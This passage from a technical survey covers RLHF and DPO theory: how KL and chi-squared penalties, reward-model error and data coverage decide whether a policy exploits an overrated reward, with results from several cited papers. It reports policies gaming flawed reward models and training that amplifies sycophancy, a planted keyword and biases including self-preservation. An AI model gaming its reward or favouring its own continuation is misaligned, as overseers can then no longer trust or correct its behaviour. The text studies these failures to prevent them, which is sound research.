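Fluri and colleagues also prove a theorem for standard RLHF, in which raters compare pairs of responses sampled from π_ref, so μ = π_ref. The prompts may come from any distribution, and error is now measured in predicted choice probabilities. The KL-regularized policy can still have a regret of L or more if, for every prompt, π_ref gives a low enough (but positive) probability to at least one sufficiently bad response.

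The opening example suggests why. As a response's reference probability p falls, the overestimate of its reward needed to overcome the penalty grows only like λ·log(1/p), while the share of comparisons that include the response falls like 2p. The error in a choice probability is at most 1, so the response adds at most about 2p to the mean error, however large the overestimate.

How often this happens in practice depends on how common large overestimates are. If overestimates of size t have probability p(t) under π_ref, the closed form weights them by p(t)·e^(t/λ), so the penalty limits their effect only if p(t) falls fast enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with light-tailed errors, weakening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high true utility. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies achieve arbitrarily high learned reward but no more utility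 than the base model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, which is a reason not to assume the worst case for existing systems, but they warn that future sources of reward may be different.

### Adding a chi-squared penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that KL divergence is the wrong measure of distance. It averages log(π/π_ref), whereas the coverage coefficient averages π/π_ref. The 69% policy from the opening example has a KL divergence of 5.7 but a coverage coefficient of about 4,700. With an overestimate of 1, the root mean square error is 0.01, and multiplying it by the square root of the coverage coefficient gives 0.01·√4,700 ≈ 0.69, the amount by which the reward model overstates the policy's reward.

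Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared term to the penalty, which becomes

λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (λ/2)·E_π_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²].

The expectation in the second term equals the coverage coefficient minus 1 when μ = π_ref. The optimal policy now satisfies

r(x) = λ·φ(π(x)/π_ref(x)) + constant, where φ(z) = z + log z.

With KL alone, φ(z) would be log z. The extra z limits π/π_ref to roughly 1 + R/λ, where R is the reward range, instead of e^(R/λ). For R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is roughly 11 instead of 22,000, and the response in the opening example gets 0.09% of the probability instead of 69%.

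For λ = 0.1, the table shows how much a reward model must overestimate one response before that response gets half the probability. All the responses are in fact equally good, and the reward model makes no other mistakes.

| Reference probability | Overestimate needed, KL | Mean error | Overestimate needed, KL + chi-squared | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 0.054 |
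| 0.0001 | 0.92 | 0.00009 | 501 | 0.050 |
| 0.000001 | 1.38 | 0.0000014 | 50,001 | 0.050 |

With a KL penalty alone, the mean reward error needed to produce a policy with a large loss shrinks as the response becomes rarer. With the combined penalty, it stays at about λ/2 however rare the response is.

Substituting the new expression for r into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives a variant of DPO called χPO. The constant cancels as it does in DPO, and the developer maximizes

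Σ_i log σ(λφ(π(x_i)/π_ref(x_i)) − λφ(π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i))).

The loss replaces the logarithm in DPO's loss with φ, and Huang and colleagues also clip the difference inside σ to between −2R and 2R. The KL term is necessary because a policy optimal under a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, and the formula for r then fails. The KL term can have a much smaller weight than the chi-squared term without changing the guarantee.

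The stronger penalty also limits how much the policy can favor good responses. In the sky-color example with exact rewards and λ = 0.25, the KL-regularized policy gives the clear explanation 95% of the time, but the combined penalty reduces this to 45%. Lowering λ to 0.075 restores the 95%, so a fairer comparison is between KL at 0.25 and the combined penalty at 0.075. At these settings, if a bad response has a reference probability of 0.0001 and the reward model scores it 2 higher than all the others, its probability rises to 23% under the KL penalty and 0.24% under the combined penalty.

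### The single-policy guarantee

For any comparison policy π′ and a suitable λ, χPO's policy π satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

J(π′) − J(π) ≤ V·e^(2R)·√(C·log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here C is the coverage coefficient of π′ under π_ref, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and V bounds the reward differences that these policies can represent. The class must contain the optimal policy for the combined penalty. The trained policy's coverage does not appear, so χPO gives the same kind of protection as pessimism without requiring rewards to be linear in known features.

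The proof relies on the chi-squared penalty growing with the coverage coefficient, which also determines the bound on the reward error. Let s be the root mean square error of the rewards on the data, and let C_π be the trained policy's coverage coefficient. The reward model overstates the policy's reward by at most about √C_π·s, and the penalty subtracts about λC_π/2, so the difference is at most s²/(2λ) for any C_π. A KL penalty cannot offset the error this way, because C_π can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

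A smaller λ increases s²/(2λ), and a larger one makes the policy too cautious. The best λ depends on C, which the developer does not know. Setting λ proportional to 1/√n does not require knowing C, but the bound then contains C instead of √C.

The bound still depends strongly on the reward range. The factor e^(2R) is about 7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5, and the number of comparisons required grows with the square of this factor. Huang and colleagues call this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but part of the factor may come from the proof, as with Zhu and colleagues' bound.

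The theorem also assumes that both responses in each pair are sampled from π_ref. If they come from μ instead, the coverage coefficient can grow by a factor of up to e^B, so the same argument should work with up to e^B times as many comparisons. A developer could penalize π/μ instead, but would need to know the probability of each response under μ, which is difficult when the comparisons come from a public pool of many models.

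### Does DPO fail where χPO succeeds?

Huang and colleagues construct a problem with four responses. The first has probability 1/2 under π_ref and reward 0.5. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each. One has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the developer does not know which. The fourth response has the remaining probability and reward 0. For large n, there is about a 14% chance that no comparison includes either rare response. In that case, the developer cannot tell from the data which of the two possible reward functions is correct, and may pick the wrong one.

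If that happens with n = 10,000 and λ = 0.054, DPO splits its probability almost evenly between the first response and the bad rare one, and the average reward is 0.25. With the same λ, χPO gives the first response 99.9% of the time, and the average reward is almost 0.5. At λ = 0.05, DPO reduces the first response's probability from 50% to 31% and favors a response that no rater saw. Huang and colleagues note that this resembles a known problem in which DPO makes both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely.

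DPO would avoid this failure with a larger λ. At λ = 0.1, it gives the first response 98% of the time. To show that no single λ is enough in general, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the rewards differ only slightly, so that a large λ prevents the policy from strongly favoring the better response. With constant probability, DPO's loss is then at least on the order of 1/log n for every λ, compared with 1/√n for χPO. The same lower bound holds for a variant that adds a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO's loss. The theorem shows that DPO improves more slowly with n, but it doesn't show that the loss is large at realistic n, because the proven minimum is only about 0.003 for a million comparisons.

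Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1b, a model with one billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged its summaries against those in the dataset on 512 prompts.

| λ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerated a weak penalty and long training much better, but its best result was within the margin of error of DPO's. It also had an advantage in tuning, because the team searched over two additional parameters of φ for χPO alone. The same λ imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, which probably explains some of the difference. The comparisons date from 2020, before Pythia existed, so they were not samples from π_ref as the theorem requires. The robustness therefore survived some mismatch, though the experiment did not vary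 its size.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also recommend a chi-squared penalty, but assume less about the reward model. Its scores only need to correlate with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, which here serves as both μ and π_ref. They prove that the learned reward minus a suitable chi-squared term gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that the penalty must be stronger when the correlation is weaker. In four test settings, including RLHF, chi-squared penalties tended to be less sensitive to λ than KL penalties and often led to higher true reward.

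### Counting the penalty as part of the goal

The results so far measure a policy by its true reward alone. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract the penalty from that reward. Coming within t of the optimum on this measure takes a number of samples proportional to 1/t instead of 1/t². With a KL penalty, their method uses pessimism and needs good coverage of the optimal policy, and they prove that some dependence on that coverage is unavoidable. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites the KL result as a sharp guarantee for fixed datasets.

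With a chi-squared penalty, or any other f-divergence with strongly convex f, Zhao and colleagues need neither pessimism nor coverage. A small reward error e changes π/π_ref by about (π/π_ref)·e/λ under KL, but by at most about e/λ under chi-squared. The loss is therefore roughly the average of e²/λ over π under KL, and over π_ref under chi-squared.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the data come from π_ref, so fitting the reward model directly reduces its average error over π_ref. If the data come from μ, fitting reduces the average error over μ instead, and the error over π_ref can be up to e^B times larger. The mismatch between μ and π_ref therefore brings back a coverage requirement. Near-optimality for the regularized objective is also a lenient standard, because with a large λ a policy can meet it while earning much less true reward than the best policy.

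### Prompt shift, policy shift and clipping

In practice, developers estimate the objective from a finite number of prompts and responses. They often clip the log ratio ℓ = log(π/π_ref) to between −c and c, because a few extreme samples can make training unstable. Tang and colleagues bound the difference between this estimate and the true objective for rewards between 0 and 1. With m prompts and K responses per prompt, the difference for a fixed policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most the sum of three terms:

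- a sampling error of (1 + 2λc)·(√(log(4/δ)/(2m)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2mK)));
- a reward shift error of C_prompt·C_policy·s, where s is again the reward model's root mean square error on its data;
- a clipping error of λ·E_π[max(|ℓ| − c, 0)].

C_prompt and C_policy are the square roots of the coverage coefficients for prompts and responses. Suppose coding questions make up 5% of the prompts that raters saw and 50% of those that users send. Then C_prompt is 2.3. If C_policy is 2.5, as it is for the λ = 1 policy in the sky-color example, the reward model's error could grow by a factor of up to 5.8. A developer would reduce C_prompt by collecting more comparisons on coding questions, and C_policy by keeping the policy closer to the data.

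More samples do not reduce the clipping error. For the 69% policy from the opening example, ℓ is 8.8 on the overestimated response, so clipping at c = 5 leaves out 0.26 of a penalty of 0.57. Optimizing the clipped objective leads to a worse policy, because the penalty on that response can never exceed λc = 0.5. This is less than the response's fitted lead of 1, so the optimal policy gives it more than 99% of the time.

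Tang and colleagues suggest choosing c so that the fraction of samples clipped shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 prompts, four responses each and δ = 0.05, that fraction is about 4.4%. This choice minimizes their bound for a fixed policy, but during training it could remove the penalty from the rare, extreme responses it should discourage.

Tang and colleagues assume that μ = π_ref, but their proof uses the source of the data only in the reward shift error. The bound therefore also holds if μ replaces π_ref in that error and π_ref remains in the KL term. Unlike χPO's guarantee, the bound depends on the trained policy's own coverage, so it can be used to detect that a policy's score is unreliable but does not prevent training from producing such a policy. More comparisons from the same source reduce s, and comparisons of responses from the current policy can reduce C_policy.

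## Fixed comparisons versus fresh samples from the model

A developer can sample new responses from the model throughout training, but only some uses of them provide new information about what people prefer.

| What the developer does with new responses | Who judges them | Effect on μ |
|---|---|---|
| Uses them to measure the KL divergence from π_ref | Nobody | None |
| Scores them with the existing reward model | The reward model | None |
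| Shows them to raters and refits the reward model | People | Adds the current policy's responses |

Standard RLHF scores new responses and penalizes divergence from the reference policy, but it collects no new comparisons. DPO on a fixed dataset uses no new responses. Papers use "online" for both standard RLHF and methods that keep asking raters for comparisons, although only the latter change μ.

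### A response that raters never saw

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that new samples can matter even when nobody judges them. Suppose π_ref answers the sky question with a or b equally often and never with c. Raters compare samples from π_ref, so they never see c. At λ = 1, the exact solution assigns probability 73% to a, 27% to b and 0% to c.

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of a and b, because the data contain no other responses. A policy that assigns 7.3% probability to a, 2.7% to b and 90% to the false answer c therefore has the same loss as the exact solution. Collecting more comparisons of a with b would not make the losses differ.

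Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even if it also gets the overall level of the rewards nearly right. Suppose the rewards implied by the policy are 0.1 too low on both a and b. The probabilities of a and b then add up to e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, and the other 9.5% can go to c. Since π_ref never produces c, the KL divergence is infinite, and so is the loss on the KL-penalized objective.

RLHF with a separate reward model avoids this failure. Its exact solution multiplies π_ref(c) = 0 by a finite number, so c keeps a probability of zero however much the reward model overrates it. In practice, training computes the penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy starts to produce c.

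Real language models give every response some probability, so the divergence is large instead of infinite. If π_ref(c) is one in a trillion, the policy that answers with c 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 25. Even at λ = 0.1, RLHF with fitted rewards between 0 and 2 could multiply the probability of c by at most e^20, to less than 0.05%.

The theorem shows that a bad policy can fit the comparisons, but not that DPO training will find such a policy. Training starts from π_ref, and how the network generalizes determines which responses gain probability. DPO can also fail because its policy class is too limited, even if the comparisons cover every response.

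### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues use two coverage conditions to describe the difference between the methods. Global coverage requires π(x)/π_ref(x) ≤ C_glo for every possible policy π, so π_ref must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. Local coverage requires the same ratio to be at most C_loc, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref.

Let s be the root mean square error of the learned rewards under π_ref. For DPO, these are the rewards implied by the policy. Up to constant factors, the loss on the KL-penalized objective is then at most

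C_glo·s for DPO, and C_loc·s for RLHF.

For RLHF, the earlier bound on the optimal policy's divergence gives a KL ball of radius R/λ, where R is the range of the fitted rewards. This argument needs bounded rewards. If the reward model could give c an arbitrarily high score, the same example would make RLHF fail whenever π_ref(c) is positive. Developers usually clip or normalize rewards, which rules this out. DPO has no comparable step, because its implied reward is a log ratio of probabilities and has no natural bound.

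C_loc is never larger than C_glo, but it can still be very large. Song and colleagues note that when a policy has KL divergence k, a response to which it assigns probability π(x) can have a density ratio as high as exp(k/π(x)). So local coverage does not remove the problem of rare, overrated responses.

Both bounds assume that μ = π_ref. If μ and π_ref differ, the ratio π/μ can be up to e^B times as large as π/π_ref. Scoring fresh samples with the old reward model does not change this, and it does not solve the earlier problem of bad responses that are rare under μ but common under π_ref.

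A response outside the data can be better than any response in it. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where raters compare only the first two. If the true reward weights are (1, 10), the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, so the third response is the best. (The published weights are in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst.) From that comparison, both DPO and RLHF can learn that the second feature is better and shift probability from the first two responses to the third.

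One simulation of this used 100 responses described by 16 features, with 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. Both methods raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among those 50. In another simulation, 500 responses had no shared features and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO then raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although the data held no evidence about their quality. Developers often see the probability of preferred responses fall with DPO, and this can therefore be a sign of either successful generalization or the failure in the sky example.

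### Adding unlabeled samples to DPO

Song and colleagues propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss on the fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on new samples from the current policy. It needs no new comparisons or reward model. They tested it on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
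| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The reduction in KL divergence is clear, but the difference in win rate for the smaller model is less than twice the standard deviation across the three runs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on comparisons of responses from other models, HyPO raised the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 chat benchmark from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

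HyPO still did worse at summarization than published results for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm developers have most often used for RLHF. Controlling the divergence therefore explains only part of standard RLHF's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalize better than DPO's implied reward.

### Why the KL penalty can save comparisons

Collecting fresh comparisons is expensive, so the number needed matters. Let ε be the acceptable loss on the KL-penalized objective. Earlier analyses required on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, the same as without a penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) reduced this to the order of 1/ε in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*.

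The earlier analyses bounded the loss by the average size of the reward error, which shrinks like 1/√n. But the identity that gave the exact solution also shows that a policy π loses exactly λ·KL(π ‖ π_λ), where π_λ is the optimal policy for the true reward. If π is the optimal policy for a slightly wrong reward, this divergence grows with the square of the error. For small errors, the loss is approximately

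Var_π(e)/(2λ),

where e is the reward error and the variance is over responses from π. The squared error shrinks like 1/n, so the loss does too.

In the original sky example with λ = 1, underrating response a by 0.5 lowers the penalized objective by 0.025. Underrating it by 0.25 lowers the objective by 0.0066, roughly a quarter as much. Without a penalty, small errors can do more harm. If two responses differ in reward by slightly less than the error, a policy that always picks the higher-scoring response can lose almost as much reward as the size of the error.

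The loss depends on errors under π, while the first comparisons come from π_ref. Zhao and colleagues therefore collect comparisons in two rounds:

1. Raters compare m pairs from π_ref, and the developer fits a reward model and computes the corresponding KL-penalized policy.
2. Raters compare n pairs from this intermediate policy, and the developer refits the reward model to all the comparisons and computes the final policy.

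The first round only has to reduce the reward error on every response to about λ. An error of that size changes the density ratio between the intermediate policy and the optimal one by at most a constant factor. The second round therefore has good coverage of the optimal policy, however poor the coverage of π_ref was. Up to constants and a logarithmic term for the complexity of the reward class, the method needs

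m ≈ e^R·D²/λ² and n ≈ e^R/(λε).

The coverage coefficient D² compares the largest squared disagreement between two reward functions on any single response with their average squared disagreement under π_ref, after removing any constant difference between the functions. With D² = 100, λ = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 1,600 comparisons in the first round and 400 in the second, before multiplying by e^R. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises the second round to 4,000 comparisons and leaves the first unchanged. For the same change in ε, an older bound of the form C²/ε² with C² = 100 would grow from 1 million to 100 million.

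Old comparisons from a different μ could probably serve as the first round. The proof uses that round only to bound the reward error on each response, so D² would have to describe coverage by μ. This could multiply m, which does not depend on ε, by up to e^B, but it would not affect n. The second round would then deliberately create another mismatch with π_ref by moving μ towards the optimal policy.

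Zhao and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least the smaller of 1/(λε) and 1/ε² comparisons, up to the complexity term and constants. The penalty therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed only when ε is smaller than λ. This reduction applies only to the penalized objective, as it does in the 2025 results on f-divergences, which reach the 1/ε rate from fixed data.

### Exploration without a bonus

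If a developer keeps collecting comparisons on fresh samples from the model, a response whose reward is underestimated may never appear again, so the estimate may never improve. The classical remedy is optimism, which adds a bonus to responses with uncertain rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL penalty can make this bonus unnecessary.

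In each round of Wu and colleagues' algorithm, a rater compares one response from the current policy with one from π_ref. The developer then refits the reward model to all comparisons so far and uses the optimal policy for the fitted reward in the next round. Wu and colleagues call this greedy because it uses the estimated rewards without adding a bonus or subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. The policy still samples responses at random, unlike the greedy policy discussed earlier.

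With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that the algorithm can choose satisfies

e^(−1/λ) ≤ π(x)/π_ref(x) ≤ e^(1/λ).

An underrated response therefore keeps at least a fraction e^(−1/λ) of its reference probability, so raters will eventually see it again. Wu and colleagues prove that the total loss over T rounds grows only like log T, compared with √T in classical problems without the penalty. Their result also covers preferences that no reward function can describe, where earlier work had achieved only √T. In simulations, greedy sampling performed about as well as methods with bonuses.

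The proven bound also contains a factor e^(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1, 55 at λ = 0.25 and 22,000 at λ = 0.1. A policy can lose at most 1 per round on this objective, so a bound of 22,000·log T is no better than the trivial bound of T until T reaches roughly 280,000, even with the other factors set to 1. The theorem explains why exploration bonuses may be unnecessary under a strong penalty, but it does not show that random sampling explores efficiently under a weak one.

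Wu and colleagues also obtain the 1/ε rate from fixed comparisons, without pessimism and with coverage of only the optimal policy. Song and colleagues had conjectured that RLHF with a KL penalty could not achieve a meaningful guarantee under such limited coverage. Both views can be reasonable because the probabilities that any two policies in Wu and colleagues' class assign to a response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/λ). Data that cover one policy therefore cover all of them to some extent, but at λ = 0.1 the factor is about 500 million, so that coverage can be very weak.

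### Large reward gaps

Zhao and colleagues' formulas contain the factor e^R, and Wu and colleagues restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, so neither result is much help when one response almost always beats another. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an algorithm, SE-POPO, that avoids exponential dependence on the reward range, which disproves earlier researchers' conjecture that this dependence was unavoidable. The paper also argues that the exponential dependence in earlier algorithms was a real limitation and not just the result of a loose proof.

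In the earlier example with rewards of 10, 9 and 0, comparisons with the weakest response barely distinguish the other two. For the same reason, pairing every new response with a sample from π_ref could waste comparisons once the current policy is much better than π_ref.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the exponential factor by optimizing preference regret, with an exploration bonus designed for it. Preference regret measures losses in preference probabilities instead of rewards, and probabilities stay between 0 and 1 however large the reward range is. But the win rates of the responses with rewards 10 and 9 against the weak response differ by less than 0.01 percentage points, so a small preference regret implies a small loss of reward only if the opponent is strong enough.

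### The online and offline experiments of 2024

Experiments in 2024 tested whether new samples help when an existing reward model scores them. The reward model learns from the same fixed comparisons that offline training uses, so the new samples add no human judgements, and it isn't obvious that they should help.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on four public datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human raters to relabel every comparison, then trained 770-million-parameter policies with the IPO loss. Offline training used the datasets' own pairs, while online training sampled pairs from the current policy and labeled them with a learned preference model.

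At the same KL divergence, online training generally produced better policies, and its best policy beat the best offline one on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness, but smaller for the other two. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline version but only one configuration for the online version, so better tuning does not explain the online advantage.

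Broader coverage does not fully explain why online training does better than offline training. Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. This policy saw the same responses and labels as the online one, but on three of the four datasets it was little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, a chat dataset, it came close to online training. Slight shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the pairs need to come from a policy close to the current one, but not necessarily from the current one itself.

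The result depended on the loss and the size of the policy. With a simpler loss that only imitates the preferred response in each pair, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the gap between the two also narrowed on two of three tasks. The coverage theory may describe large models better than the main experiment suggests.

Tang and colleagues also varied the pairs used for offline training, which directly tests how the distance between μ and π_ref matters.

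| Source of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, which π_ref had learned to imitate | Among the best |
| π_ref and an online policy after 800 steps | Among the best |
| Online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Slightly better than π_ref |

After 4,000 steps, the online policy wrote much better responses than π_ref, but comparisons between those better responses were poor training data for a policy starting from π_ref. Having at least one response close to π_ref mattered more than high quality or a large contrast within the pair. This supports keeping μ near π_ref for offline methods, at least with the IPO loss.

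The experiments also suggest that a separate preference model generalizes better. It classified 70–90% of its training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70% when used as classifiers. On new samples, the preference model's accuracy declined as the online policy moved away from the original data. At that point, the developer could learn which of the policy's new responses people prefer only by collecting fresh comparisons.

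*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines when recent samples matter most. In its simplest language task, the true reward depended only on the length of the response. The researchers trained with PPO, collecting 64 to 256 samples at a time but always updating on 64, so with larger batches, later updates used samples from older versions of the policy.

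Fresher samples led to faster learning and higher true reward when the reward favored the shortest responses, which π_ref rarely produced. They made little difference when it favored the average length of 203, which π_ref produced often. In a further test, 95% of the responses in the comparison data were shortened, while π_ref continued to write longer ones. Fresher samples still helped, and the gaps in learned reward were larger than without this mismatch. But a reward model can easily extrapolate a preference for short responses, so this is a mild test of what happens when μ differs from π_ref.

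Fresh samples also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on simulated human preferences. In the length tasks, DPO on freshly sampled pairs outperformed both offline DPO and PPO when good responses were rare under π_ref. Reusing each sample for up to eight updates did not hurt PPO, which excludes samples that have become too unlikely under the current policy.

Both teams used simulated raters and models that are small by current standards, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to current models. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a large contrast between paired responses did not make up for distance from π_ref, but Olmo 3's developers used strongly contrasting pairs from other models in 2025.

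### When a model supplies its own comparisons

Collecting comparisons of the current model's responses improves coverage of the kinds of responses it already produces. But if two properties nearly always occur together in those responses, the comparisons cannot show which property raters prefer.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case by training a seven-billion-parameter model so that its better responses tended to contain the irrelevant keyword "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked the model's own responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the team ran RLHF on the resulting pairs. The share of responses containing the keyword rose from 19% to 100% under both PPO and DPO.

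The raters had no preference for the keyword. When Hahm and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 pairs of responses that differed mainly in the keyword, it preferred the response without the keyword 79% of the time. The fitted reward model preferred the response with the keyword 77% of the time. Only the preferred response had the keyword in 41% of the training pairs, and only the rejected response had it in 0.1%. A survey with human raters gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%.

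In the linear model used earlier, this is a direction in which the comparisons hardly vary. Comparing responses from other models could add that variation, so a mismatch between μ and π_ref would be useful here.

But a better reward model would not solve the whole problem. Hahm and colleagues also sampled up to 16 responses from the model and kept the one that scored highest under independent reward models. The keyword became more common as the number of samples grew, even though these reward models' scores did not favor it. Suppose π_ref produces good responses with the keyword 49% of the time, good ones without it 1% of the time, and poor ones without it the remaining 50%. Even with exact rewards, RLHF multiplies the probabilities of all equally good responses by the same factor, which preserves the 49:1 ratio. As λ falls, the share of responses with the keyword approaches 98%.

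Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. Let g(x) be 1 if a response shows some behavior and 0 otherwise. When λ is large, RLHF changes the behavior's frequency by approximately

Cov_π_ref(g, r)/λ = p(1 − p)·(r̄₁ − r̄₀)/λ.

Here p is its frequency under π_ref, and r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the average fitted rewards of responses with and without it. The comparison distribution μ can affect this change through the fitted reward, but π_ref determines the correlation that RLHF amplifies. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, where raters themselves may favor responses that agree with the user's stated beliefs. They derive the smallest change to the reward that stops sycophancy from increasing, a penalty on agreement. The same approach could work for the keyword, but the developer would have to know to penalize it.

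The bias can be more harmful than a keyword. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses also made nine other biases more common, including brand promotion, sexism and self-preservation. Hahm and colleagues report that specialized reward models and repeated rounds of RLHF did not remove the problem without lowering response quality.

The researchers deliberately created the correlation between quality and bias, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces one this strong. When they made the biased and unbiased responses similar in quality, the bias did not grow. A developer who collects fresh comparisons could therefore check whether any unwanted property is much more common among the responses raters prefer. If it is, adding edited pairs that differ only in that property would correct the reward model, but making the property less common in the trained policy's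 responses could still require a penalty or a different π_ref.

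## Reward and policy classes too limited to fit every comparison

If no reward function in the developer's model class matches the true reward, the comparison distribution μ determines which errors remain in the maximum likelihood estimate, even with unlimited comparisons. Disagreement among users can cause a similar misfit, but here all raters share one true reward.

Suppose responses are short, medium or long, with true rewards of 0, 2 and 1. The reward model is linear in length, so its score changes by the same amount from short to medium as from medium to long. Both μ and π_ref produce short and medium responses 49% of the time each and long ones 2% of the time, so most comparisons between responses of different lengths are between short and medium ones. With unlimited data, the fitted reward rises by 1.65 per step, and the model scores long responses above medium ones even though their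 true reward is lower.

| Policy | Short | Medium | Long | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Trained on the first reward model, λ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 1.45 |
| Trained further on a refitted reward model | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 1.60 |

The first round of training helps only because the penalty stops it early. At λ = 0.25, the policy would write long responses 97% of the time, and the average reward would be only 1.03.

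*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes this problem for RLHF with a separate reward model. Maximum likelihood finds the best reward model for the responses raters compared, while training needs the best one for the responses the current policy produces. Once training has changed the policy, these are generally different models, so standard RLHF may not converge to an optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons and training. The problem arises even when the comparisons are sampled from the reference policy (μ = π_ref), but not when the reward class contains the true reward.

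### Reweighting old comparisons

A developer can refit the reward model to the current policy's responses without asking raters for anything new. Each comparison of x with y gets the importance weight

w(x, y) = π(x)π(y) / (μ(x)μ(y)).

The raters' choice probabilities cancel from this ratio because they do not depend on which model wrote the responses. In the length example, weighting raises the share of medium–long comparisons from 2% to 48%. The refitted reward falls by 0.72 per step. The last row of the table shows the result of training further from the current policy, using that policy as the new reference. An average of 1.60 is about the best that any reward based only on length can achieve from this π_ref.

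Let W be the largest possible weight and C the largest possible loss on one comparison. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the refitted model's expected loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the lowest loss in the class by at most

4W·Rad_n + W·C·√(2 log(2/δ)/n).

The Rademacher complexity Rad_n measures how flexible the reward class is, and it shrinks as n grows for the usual bounded classes. The refit therefore converges to the best reward model for the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that repeated refitting and training will reach the optimal policy.

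Large weights make the refit noisy. In the length example, only about 200 of the 10,000 comparisons are between medium and long responses, and these mostly determine the fit after weighting. The problem is worse for language models, because the density ratio of a response is a product over its tokens. If training makes each of 50 tokens 10% more likely, the ratio is 117, and a comparison of two such responses has a weight of about 13,800. The bound grows in proportion to W, so the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to W² to keep the bound constant.

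The developer must also know the probability of every response under μ. An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization, weights DPO's loss by the current policy's probabilities alone. Ackermann and colleagues show that these are correct importance weights only if μ is uniform.

### How much the weights contribute

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the full weights on a two-dimensional problem with a bumpy reward function and a reward model with only four hidden units. Under standard RLHF, the true reward rose and then fell. When they refit the reward model using the weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

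They then trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using an eight-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They used the same reward model to judge the new summaries against the dataset's reference summaries.

| Policy | DPO | Standard RLHF | Two rounds with refits | Three rounds with refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
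| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

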